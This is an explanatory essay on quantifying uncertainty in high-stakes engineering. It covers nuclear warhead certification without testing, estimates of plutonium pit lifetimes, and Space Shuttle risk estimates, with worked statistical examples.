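The 2009 committee used two scenarios to show that a 10 percent chance of failure can mean two different things. In Scenario A, imprecise manufacturing makes the devices differ, and 10 percent of them fail. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, and every device would fail if that property had any of 10 percent of its plausible values.

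To keep the two cases apart, the committee recommended that the laboratories look into "probability of frequency", Kaplan's format of a probability for each possible failure rate. It is most useful when a weapon has both problems, as real ones probably would. Suppose there is a 90 percent probability that 1 device in 100 fails, and a 10 percent probability that half of them do. The chance that a single device fails is

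$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.5=5.9\%$$

An analyst who used only the 5.9 percent figure and treated failures as independent would calculate the chance that two devices both fail as $0.059^2$, or 0.35 percent. The correct probability is $0.9\times 0.01^2+0.1\times 0.5^2$, or 2.5 percent, about seven times as high.

Tighter manufacturing would help in Scenario A, but only better measurements of the material or a design that tolerates the bad values would help in Scenario B. Diegert and colleagues suggest that analysts say "frequency" or "belief" instead of the unqualified word "probability" when they report to decision makers.

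The committee noticed that the laboratories already employed experts in this kind of analysis but hardly used them for QMU. Sandia, for example, had applied such analysis to nuclear reactors and waste repositories.

### What the codes leave out

The estimates of $M$ and $U$ for the nuclear package come largely from simulation, and the National Academies committee listed five limits on these simulations. The codes omit some physics, possibly including effects nobody has recognised as important, and represent other physics only crudely. Computers could not run the best models on a grid fine enough for the results to converge. Data on materials are imprecise, and few experiments measure the quantities of interest. Computers have become much faster since 2009, but this mainly helps with grid resolution.

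In practice the laboratories concentrated on imprecise inputs. They ran a code many times with slightly different values and recorded how much the output varied. The committee pointed out that this assumes that a flawed code can still calculate sensitivities well. The spread of the results also depends on which inputs the analysts vary and by how much. In the work the committee saw, analysts treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely, and varying additional uncertain inputs would almost certainly have widened the spread. The laboratories did not estimate the error from the coarse grid, so they could easily attribute a mismatch to the physics when the grid had caused it.

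The codes also contained four adjustable parameters, which the laboratories call "knobs", in place of processes that nobody could calculate from first principles. Designers set the knobs so that the codes matched past nuclear tests. The committee called the knobs the largest gap in the understanding of nuclear explosions. A knob may fit old tests by cancelling some other error, which it may not do for an altered weapon. Statisticians try to handle this by adding a term for the discrepancy between the model and reality. Miller says that the laboratories have since replaced some adjustable parameters with physics models based on data. This is the right remedy, though the details are classified.

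If a code matches 50 old tests, its accuracy for the next device depends on how similar that device is to those 50. In the falling-ball example, a drop of 100 metres was clearly 40 metres beyond the last check. A warhead has many relevant properties, and no agreed formula combines them into a distance from the tested devices. The committee conceded that nobody can judge this distance "without heavy reliance upon expert judgment".

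The committee concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design were "close" enough to tested ones. The laboratories have no way to measure closeness, which is a serious gap, and the committee asked them to look for one. Until they have one, the experts who want to certify a design also judge whether it is similar enough to tested designs for the existing evidence to apply.

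### Laboratories that can test and laboratories that cannot

Sandia's work shows how QMU works when tests are possible. *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2009 review, describes how the three laboratories differ.

| | Sandia | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | Non-nuclear components | Nuclear packages | Nuclear packages |
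| Source of $U$ in 2007 | Statistics | Calculation and judgement | Calculation and judgement |
| Size of $U$ in 2007 | One standard deviation | Two | One |
| Use of simulation | Fills gaps between tests | Varies the inputs for one weapon | Seeks one model that explains tests of many weapons |

For decades Sandia recorded mainly whether components passed or failed. Designers had built in such large margins that failures nearly always came from manufacturing defects. But a part can pass every year while its performance drifts towards the failure threshold. Around 2001 Sandia began to emphasise measurements, such as temperatures and densities, that reveal this drift before the part fails.

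Sandia's demonstrated margins can also be smaller than the actual ones. Diegert and colleagues distinguish the strength a component must have, the strength it has shown in tests and its actual strength. If engineers stop a test at the required level, they have demonstrated no margin, although the component might have survived far worse. A low ratio then indicates missing evidence, which another test could supply.

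Los Alamos and Livermore do not have that option for a complete nuclear package. Sandia sometimes lacks it too, because some of its components are too expensive to test in large numbers, and it cannot expose them to a nearby nuclear explosion. In those cases, its engineers face much the same problem as the nuclear package designers.

Livermore's approach is more demanding than Los Alamos's. A model that must match tests of many weapons cannot be adjusted as freely to fit each one, so agreement is better evidence that the physics is right. The Los Alamos approach describes how imprecise inputs affect the results for one weapon, but mostly does not address errors in the model itself. The committee thought it healthy that the laboratories used different methods, but complained that nobody had organised a comparison of them.

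### The worst case that the evidence allows

Analysts can avoid hidden assumptions by stating everything they claim to know and calculating the highest failure probability consistent with it. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), one of whom worked at Los Alamos, developed this method in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*.

In their notation, $f$ is a possible rule that turns inputs into performance, and $\mu$ is a possible probability distribution for the inputs. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every pair that fits the stated information. The upper bound is the largest failure probability in the set:

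$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A})=\sup_{(f,\mu)\in\mathcal{A}}\mu[\text{failure under } f]$$

The smallest failure probability among the pairs in the set is a lower bound. If the true pair is in the set, the true failure probability lies between the lower and upper bounds, and nobody can narrow that range without more information.

Suppose a system fails when a quantity reaches 0.5, and that quantity always lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.1. The failure probability cannot exceed 20 percent. In the worst case, the quantity equals 0.5 in 20 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. A higher failure probability would push the average above 0.1.

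If analysts know only that the performance of the device with a threshold of 10 has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2, Cantelli's inequality puts its failure probability at no more than $1/(1+3^2)$, or 10 percent. A device with a 10 percent chance of scoring 10 and a 90 percent chance of scoring about 16.7 has exactly that mean and standard deviation. The 0.13 percent figure therefore depends almost entirely on assuming a Gaussian curve.

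Owhadi and colleagues' main example is a steel ball, 1.8 mm across, fired at a steel plate between 1.5 and 2.7 mm thick. The ball travels at between 2.1 and 2.8 km per second and hits the plate at up to 30 degrees from head-on. They take the gunner's point of view, so failure means that the ball does not pierce the plate. They assume that thickness, angle and speed vary independently and that the hole's area averages at least 5.5 mm².

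A traditional bound, McDiarmid's inequality, also requires the most that each input alone could change the area of the hole. Those figures are 8.86 square millimetres for thickness, 4.17 for angle and 7.20 for speed. The bound is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\times 5.5^2}{8.86^2+4.17^2+7.20^2}\right)\approx 66.4\%$$

This is true but needlessly pessimistic, because the exact worst case for the same information is 43.7 percent. If the analysts also trust a formula for hole size that the team fitted to 56 experiments, the worst case falls to 37.9 percent. This worst case occurs when about 38 percent of the plates have the greatest thickness and the rest have the least, and every ball hits head-on at 2.29 km per second, just too slowly to pierce the thick plates.

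Engineers can use that description to decide what to investigate. If they can show that plates do not come in such a mixture, they can use that fact to narrow the set and calculate a tighter bound. But the bound can be wrong if the true behaviour is not in the set, and some of the physics missing from weapons codes may be of this kind. A cautious set may also give a bound too high to be useful. A bound of 38 percent, for example, would not be low enough to certify a warhead. Aviation engineers, by comparison, work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

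### The record

Certification depends heavily on expert judgement, and past nuclear tests offer a way to estimate how often that judgement was wrong. JASON proposed counting the tests that surprised their planners, either because the yield was not what they expected or because there was a yield when they expected none. After informal talks with laboratory staff, it estimated about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent. It suggested that a historian from outside the weapons programme should do a proper count.

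JASON thought 2 percent was probably too high for today's warheads, which designers have studied more thoroughly than many of the devices in those tests. But the designers whose predictions produced that figure learned from each surprising result. Most current designers have never seen a nuclear test contradict their predictions, so their error rate could be higher or lower, and no one can tell which from the old test record.

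A more recent check comes from the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that compresses capsules of hydrogen fuel until they undergo fusion. The problem has much in common with weapons physics, and the laboratory used similar methods. The goal was ignition, meaning that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. According to Miller, a 1997 National Academies report called ignition likely, although he has heard that the committee's members privately put the odds at 50-50. In 2005 the target date was 2010. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, when 2.1 megajoules of laser light produced about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

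By then Livermore's forecasters had combined large numbers of simulations with the results of earlier shots. They made a forecast before the successful shot, but the public accounts of it differ, and all date from after the event. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* puts the probability at around 50 percent a week beforehand, much higher than for any earlier design. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) calls it high. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives a figure of 74 percent from *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*.

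The discrepancy may reflect different versions of the model. One success is compatible with both numbers, and the team had never before made such a forecast ahead of a shot, so there was no record to show whether its probabilities were well calibrated.

Miller argues that ignition should increase confidence in stockpile stewardship, because both depend on the same advances in simulation, measurement and materials science. This is partly right, in that the ignition team predicted a result that nobody had produced, which is harder than reproducing old data. But it did so after years of failed shots that each helped to correct the model. The early forecasts, made without such corrections, were too optimistic by about 12 years. Warhead designers have no new full-scale failures to learn from, but their task is easier because they mostly assess small changes to devices that have already worked.

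### The dispute over new tests

In September 2025 Mark Schneider argued in a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy that more than 30 years without tests had made American warheads less reliable, and that testing should resume. Miller replied in November. He helped create the stewardship programme, so he has a stake in its reputation, but in 1992 he had told Congress that restricting testing further would be imprudent.

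Schneider compares stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without a test flight. Miller replies that a warhead that has been through a life-extension programme is more like an overhauled 1980s Chevrolet, whose original model was tested. This is a good reply for the present stockpile, but it will be weaker for the next generation of warheads because the laboratories, as Miller acknowledges, are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested.

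Schneider also argues that nobody can show how aged weapons will perform without exploding some. Miller says the laboratories regularly show this by measuring how each material changes and testing the effects in non-nuclear experiments. They can, for instance, set off old high explosive and measure it directly. Plutonium is harder to assess because nobody has any as old as the weapons may become. Miller says that in every case so far the risk has been minimal and a nuclear test would hardly have reduced it. Outsiders cannot check this because most of the evidence is secret.

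Schneider and Miller disagree about the yearly assessments. Schneider writes that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories have vested interests, while Miller describes the reviews as intense and independent. But Miller also recommends a mandatory external review with access to all the data, and says the last one took place in 1999. His recommendation partly supports Schneider's criticism, because the usual reviewers come from the same small community as the designers.

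Schneider and Miller also disagree about the cost of testing. Schneider claims that one year's budget for the ignition laser, which Miller puts at about $400 million, would pay for enough tests to assure the stockpile. The 1985 testing programme cost $548 million, or roughly $1.65 billion in today's money, and Miller expects a new one to cost considerably more. The comparison is not quite fair to Schneider, who has a much smaller programme in mind.

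A small programme would answer only some questions, though. Three successes in three tests would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a reliability below 37 percent. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row. A few tests would be far more informative about an error that affects every warhead of a type, as in Scenario B. The case for testing is therefore strongest when there is a specific doubt about the science. Miller likewise holds that the laboratories should identify a need first and then design a test for it.

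Miller's main worry about the laboratories is overconfidence. He doubts that a few demonstrations would help, because they would probably succeed and make designers more confident still. Only a large programme of difficult designs, with frequent failures, would make them humbler, and he considers such a programme unnecessary and too expensive. He comes close to accepting that the moratorium has a drawback that simulation cannot remove. Nuclear testing checked the designers' judgement as well as the weapons, and nothing has fully replaced that check.

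American policy on testing has been unclear since the end of October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons testing, and that some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missiles. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which was meant. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up with American knowledge.

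The moratorium on nuclear explosions still appears to hold in practice. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described the explosion as a way to better detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked it to allegations that China is conducting such tests in secret.

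## Plutonium ageing: predicting a lifetime nobody has observed

The primary of an American warhead contains a pit, a ball or shell of plutonium that conventional explosives crush until a chain reaction starts. The plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the pit, and the laboratories need to know when this damage will use up the weapon's performance margin. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so lifetimes differ between weapons.

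Pits in the current stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old, according to *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026). Even the first pit, which exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, would be only 81 years old today, so any claim that a pit will last 100 years is a prediction about an age no pit has reached.

### How a pit damages itself

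According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, about one plutonium-239 atom in 30,000 decays each year. Over 50 years, that is about one in 600. Each decaying atom emits an alpha particle and becomes uranium. The two fly apart and knock nearby atoms out of place. The alpha particle then picks up electrons and becomes helium, which can collect in tiny bubbles.

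Scientists worried most about changes in the metal's structure. Pits mostly contain plutonium in its "delta" form, which a little gallium keeps stable. The denser "alpha" form differs in volume by nearly 20 percent, so a shift from one to the other could crack the pit. Radiation also makes some reactor metals swell as empty pockets form inside them. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of a 2006 JASON study, found no sign of such swelling in aged plutonium and gave theoretical reasons not to expect it. Much of the radiation damage also repairs itself as atoms move back into place, a process called annealing.

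Scientists can calculate changes in composition with confidence because they know the half-lives accurately. If nothing else happened to the metal, these changes would imply lifetimes of several hundred to over a thousand years.

### From damage to a lifetime

Hemley and colleagues assume that the margin $M$ shrinks at a steady rate $S$, which scientists know to within $\delta S$. Certification requires the margin to exceed its uncertainty $U$, so the lifetime $T$ is the age at which the two are equal. If the error in the rate is independent of the uncertainty about a new pit, then

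$$M_0-ST=\sqrt{U_0^2+(\delta S\,T)^2}$$

where $M_0$ and $U_0$ are the values for a new pit. Take an imaginary warhead with a margin of 6 and an uncertainty of 2, which loses 0.02 units of margin a year. If that rate is exact, the lifetime is 200 years. If it could be off by 0.02, the lifetime falls to 133 years. Better experiments that halved this error would raise the lifetime to 169 years, although the plutonium would be ageing exactly as before. A "minimum lifetime" is therefore partly a measure of how much scientists know, and a pit that reaches it need not fail.

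The method of combining errors also matters, especially for weapons with little margin. Simple addition would reduce the 133 years to 100. With a starting margin of 2.5 instead of 6, it would reduce 22.5 years to 12.5. Hemley and colleagues concluded that for such weapons the small margin was the main problem and plutonium ageing was secondary.

### What the evidence can and cannot settle

The laboratories looked for signs of ageing in old nuclear tests, which had used pits of various ages. Some of the measurements were accurate to within 1 to 3 percent, and Hemley and colleagues found no evidence in them of an ageing process that would harm the stockpile within a century. But the United States stopped testing 47 years after Trinity, so none of its tests could have used a pit older than that.

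Samples from old pits provide direct evidence of natural ageing. In a 2012 account posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organisation, Livermore described samples from pits that were 15 to 44 years old at the time of the original study. By 2012 the oldest had reached 50. If the laboratories still have the oldest samples, these are now about 64 years old, at least 16 years older than any pit in the stockpile, and should give early warning of ageing problems.

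Laboratory measurements are hard to relate to an exploding weapon. Aged plutonium is stronger than new plutonium when it is pulled slowly at room temperature. But an implosion deforms the metal far faster and at enormous pressure, and in 2006 nobody knew whether the slow measurements were relevant to those conditions.

To study greater ages, the laboratories add plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. A sample with 5 percent plutonium-238 would undergo about 15 times as many decays as normal, or roughly 150 years' worth in a decade. Livermore's artificially aged samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years by 2012.

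Annealing, however, does not automatically speed up by the same factor. Suppose radiation creates defects at a rate $g$ and annealing removes a fraction $r$ of them each year. The number of defects then settles at $g/r$. If $g$ rises 15-fold and $r$ stays the same, the sample ends up with 15 times as many defects as a naturally aged pit would ever have. Warming the sample raises $r$, so the laboratories keep samples at several temperatures to try to match natural annealing. Hemley and colleagues found that naturally aged plutonium and plutonium aged at the faster rate were similar in several respects, including changes in density and strength.

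They hoped that samples with a century or more of equivalent ageing would allow "an interpolation rather than an extrapolation". This is true for the number of decays, but scientists must still extrapolate from fast ageing to slow ageing, and they could miss a process that depends on elapsed time.

Subcritical experiments come closer to weapon conditions, because explosives drive real plutonium inwards. A new machine in Nevada, Scorpius, will take X-ray images of the last stages of such an implosion, but it is behind schedule. Even these experiments cannot show how much energy an aged pit would release, so the laboratories rely on simulation codes that they checked against tests of younger pits.

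### Three assessments

The two design laboratories finished their first full assessment in 2006 and gave most pits a minimum lifetime of at least 85 years, according to the official announcement that Arms Control Wonk (2006) reproduced. JASON reviewed the same work and found that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The laboratories had already proposed or begun remedies for the rest. The finding covered only plutonium, and NNSA noted then that ageing explosives, corrosion and other defects could also make a warhead unreliable.

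JASON returned to the subject in November 2019 with a short letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress the following April. By then experiments had found some changes in aged plutonium. JASON saw no impending problem but complained that the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority. It also warned that the codes might be "out of their domain of validity" for aged pits.

The letter is best known for JASON's call for the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". JASON urged this largely because of how long it would take to rebuild the factories and expertise. Even in the best case, it expected the stockpile to include some 80-year-old pits before replacement was complete. JASON did not withdraw the 100-year estimate.

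NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021. Its draft environmental impact statement, *Draft Pit Production PEIS* (2026), puts the cost of the experiments at more than $792 million between fiscal 2022 and 2030. Congress asked JASON to review the results, and JASON completed its study in March 2026. Coghlan, Kovac and Stroud (2026) complained in *Formal Comments on the Pit Production Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* that NNSA released the unclassified summary in July with its entire text blacked out. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA released the summary's text on 7 August but withheld the full report.

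In the summary, JASON says that plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly, and that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". It expects the laboratories to update their assessments of every weapon by fiscal 2030 if they get enough support. But it sets fiscal 2035 as the latest date for experiments at the facility that will house Scorpius, so the results may not be available for the 2030 assessments.

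JASON also warns that some statistical analyses are "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when the historical data come from work that was not designed to identify the effect being studied. It does not name the data, but old nuclear tests are an obvious example. If most of the older pits in those tests belonged to early designs, and those designs fell short of their predicted yields for reasons unrelated to age, an analyst could easily mistake a difference in design for an effect of age. JASON wants outside reviewers to check such analyses before anyone uses them for major decisions.

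Spaulding and Asplund describe the 2026 study as consistent with the earlier ones, which is true for present performance. But JASON's public summary gives no lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor replaces the 100-year figure.

### The same findings, different decisions

Congress requires NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year. NNSA (2026) prefers to use two plants, one at Los Alamos and one at Savannah River in South Carolina, with a combined maximum of 205 pits a year. The main building at Savannah River alone will cost $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). In a passage of the draft impact statement posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, NNSA gives two reasons for adding capacity: the order from Congress and the need to "mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging".

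Critics say that the second reason no longer holds. Spaulding and Asplund argue that JASON's findings do not support a requirement for 80 pits a year, let alone 205. Savannah River Site Watch points out that JASON no longer calls for production "as expeditiously as possible", but only for capabilities "that may be needed". Coghlan and colleagues add that the government has more than 15,000 pits in storage, some of which it could reuse, and that the new pits are all for new designs. NNSA interprets the 2026 findings differently, according to *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026). JASON did recommend establishing production capabilities.

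A rough calculation shows how both sides can appeal to a 100-year lifetime. Suppose a country wants to replace 4,000 pits at 80 a year, starting in 2035. The work would take 50 years, and a pit that is 37 years old today would be about 96 if it were replaced last. An official could conclude that little time is left. A critic could answer that 100 years is a minimum, that a smaller stockpile would need fewer pits, and that new pits for new warheads do not replace old ones in existing warheads.

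The critics are right that slow ageing undermines the case for urgency. There is still a case for some production capacity as insurance, because a country that waited for clear signs of failure might then need many years to build a factory. Stored pits are only a partial substitute, since they age too. But the insurance argument does not determine how many pits to make, so the figure of 205 needs some other justification.

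New pits also bring uncertainties. A factory has to show that its pits behave like those in the old tests, and a new warhead design adds further differences. Coghlan and colleagues warn that untested designs could reduce confidence in the stockpile. In its 2019 letter, JASON similarly warns that changing the explosives in existing weapons could increase the margin but take the weapons further from anything the country has tested.

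### Why a known error may not stay the same

Predicting the performance of a century-old pit is an extrapolation. Combined into one line, the equations that Berger and Smith use for model error have the form that Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001:

$$z(x)=\eta(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon$$

A measurement $z$ under conditions $x$ is the sum of the model's output $\eta$ with parameters $\theta$, the discrepancy $\delta$ and measurement noise $\varepsilon$.

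Take the imaginary warhead with a margin of 6 again, and let $x$ be its age in years. The model predicts a loss of 0.02 units of margin a year. Unknown to the modellers, a slow process adds a loss of $3(x/100)^4$.

| Age in years | Loss in the model | True loss | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
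| 100 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Suppose the modellers have data up to age 40, with a typical measurement error of 0.1. They will conclude that the discrepancy is about zero. At 100 years the model predicts a margin of 4, but the true margin is 1. With a constant uncertainty of 2, the warhead's true lifetime is about 92 years, less than half the 200 years the model predicts.

More measurements of young pits would help only a little. A hundred measurements at age 40 would probably reveal the 0.08 discrepancy, but not how it will grow. A straight line from zero through that point reaches 0.2 at 100 years, while the true curve reaches 3.

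Warhead designers also cannot measure the quantity of interest at any age. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014), which NNSA helped to fund, points out that a discrepancy fitted to one quantity cannot be used by itself to infer the error in another. For example, if a model's density for aged plutonium is off by a tenth of a percent, no general rule converts that into an error in the weapon's yield.

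### When extrapolation is justified

Oliver and colleagues start from the fact that many physical models combine a highly reliable theory with less reliable parts. The theory might be the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. To use it, modellers also need a quantity $\tau$ that the theory does not supply, such as the stress in a piece of metal, and they estimate it with a sub-model $\tau_m$. Oliver and colleagues put the error term $\epsilon_m$ there, where the error arises, instead of adding it to the final output:

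$$\mathcal{R}(u,\,\tau_m+\epsilon_m)=0,\qquad y=\mathcal{Y}(u,\,\tau_m+\epsilon_m),\qquad q=\mathcal{Q}(u,\,\tau_m+\epsilon_m)$$

The reliable theory $\mathcal{R}$ determines the state $u$ of the system. Both the observable $y$ and the quantity of interest $q$ depend on that state and on the same uncertain sub-model. Measurements of $y$ can therefore show how large $\epsilon_m$ is, and the theory lets us apply that information to $q$.

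This lets the whole model make predictions beyond past experience while each sub-model stays within its tested range. Suppose engineers design a building taller than any before it. They can still predict how it will bend, as long as the strain in each beam stays within the range that laboratories have tested. If the wind would strain a beam beyond that range, the prediction is no longer justified.

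The team tested the idea on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, which slows motion like a shock absorber. Newton's second law was the reliable theory. In the sub-models, the spring force was proportional to distance and the damping force to speed. The team had nine noisy position readings for a mass of 1 and nine for a mass of 2, and wanted to predict the top speed of a mass of 5. In the simulated system, the damper's resistance changed as it warmed up with use, but the model did not include this effect.

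The team first assumed that the model was perfect and fitted it to the readings for mass 1. The errors looked small, but several were far too large for measurement noise to explain, so the team rejected the model. The team then let the damping vary at random, and the new version fitted the readings for both masses. Oliver and colleagues argue that even this good fit would not justify a prediction for mass 5 if nobody knew why the damping varied.

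They then supposed that someone had noticed the damper warming. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so it should heat the damper less and the damping should vary less. An error range learned from mass 1 would then be at least wide enough for mass 5. To test this, the team fitted the model to mass 2 separately, and the variation needed to fit the data fell by nearly 44 percent. The final prediction gave reasonable probability to the true speed.

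The data and the statistical model were the same with and without the clue about heat, so only the physical explanation made the extrapolation reasonable. The example favours the method because the team designed the simulated reality and the explanation was correct. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an unrecognised phenomenon that affects the quantity of interest but not the measurements.

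### How far pits meet the condition

For a century-old pit, some parts of the prediction meet Oliver and colleagues' condition much better than others.

| Part of the prediction | Main evidence | Within the tested range at 100 years? |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive decay | Accurately measured half-lives | Yes |
| Density and structure before the explosion | Old samples, and artificial ageing equivalent to 150 years | Yes, if artificial ageing is a good imitation |
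| Strength and compression during implosion | Experiments on new and aged plutonium, with more planned | Partly |
| Processes that the codes represent with adjustable parameters | Nuclear tests with pits under 48 years old | Only if ageing does not affect them |

The conservation laws that govern an implosion are not in doubt, so whether the condition holds depends on the sub-models. The laboratories have tested old plutonium under gentle conditions and new plutonium under violent ones, but a prediction for an old pit must cover old plutonium under violent conditions. JASON reports that the laboratories have now directly compared the properties of new and aged plutonium, and it wants more measurements under weapon-like conditions.

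JASON's judgement about present performance is better supported by evidence than any estimate of a pit's lifetime. Today's pits are younger than the oldest naturally aged samples, and not much older than the oldest pits that a nuclear test could have used. A 100-year estimate depends much more on artificial ageing and on computer codes that may not be valid for aged pits.

In 2019 JASON suggested that the laboratories explore subcritical experiments with both new and aged pits. If the aged metal behaved as the codes predicted, the sub-models for strength and compression would have passed a test close to the conditions that matter. Subcritical experiments stop short of a nuclear explosion, so they would not test the adjustable parameters for the explosion in old pits.

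## The Space Shuttle: risk estimates later checked against 135 flights

Staff at NASA, the US space agency, estimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle before they had enough flights to measure it. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, so those estimates can be checked against outcomes, which is not yet possible for forecasts about century-old plutonium. Two Shuttles were lost, each with a crew of seven. A seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed during the 25th launch, in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003.

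Shuttle engineers were better placed to estimate risk than warhead designers, because they could test many parts on the ground and every flight tested the whole vehicle. But there were only 24 flights before the Challenger accident. With 95 percent confidence, those 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above 12 percent per flight, so any much lower estimate had to rely on something other than the flight record.

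### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000 (Feynman, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, appendix to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986). Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

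A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman excluded the early failures of new designs and suggested a rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk per flight. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the count had carried no crews, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

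Two early analyses also gave figures, which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) list in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. If the risk per flight is a constant $p$, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is

$$1-(1-p)^{135}-135\,p\,(1-p)^{134}$$

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
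|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About one in a million |
| Wiggins analysis, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins analysis, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

Exactly two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. The record is compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19, so it is not enough to settle smaller disagreements, such as whether 1 in 100 was a better estimate than 1 in 35.

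NASA could have learned before losing a shuttle that the managers' figure was wrong. A chart in Johnson (2012), *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. The seals were rubber O-rings, and hot gas had eroded some of them. On one flight it eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after being cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

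Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. In the weapons laboratories' terms, the officials had stated a margin without its uncertainty. Nobody understood why erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times worse on the next one.

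Officials did have a mathematical model of the erosion. It assumed that the depth grew as the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others half, so this scatter alone made erosion of twice the predicted depth unsurprising.

### Event trees and fault trees

Before Challenger, NASA relied mainly on a list of critical items. According to the National Academies, it classified each item by the worst that could happen if the item failed. A part whose failure could destroy the vehicle needed a waiver before the Shuttle could fly with it. The list identified many dangers but gave no probabilities, so nobody could add them up to an overall risk. The method also treated failures one at a time and as independent, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001).

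Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of a whole system from its parts. NASA's presentation *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process* defines it by much the same three questions as Kaplan and Garrick, about scenarios, likelihoods and consequences. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that NASA turned away from the method because early results were so pessimistic, and that its use grew significantly only after the Challenger accident.

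An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In a made-up example, a spacecraft's main power supply fails on 1 flight in 50. The spacecraft has two backup units, and if both fail, the pilots have an even chance of landing safely without power.

| Main power | Backup power | Landing without power | Outcome | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 98% |
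| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | Almost 2% |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Safe | 1 in a million |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Loss | 1 in a million |

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and here it supplies the chance that backup power fails. Suppose that a backup unit fails if its fuel valve sticks, which happens 0.6 percent of the time, or if its pump jams, which happens 0.4 percent of the time. Either fault is enough, so the analyst adds the two small probabilities and gets about 1 percent. Backup power is lost only if both units fail, so the analyst multiplies and gets $0.01\times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing the spacecraft is then

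$$\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

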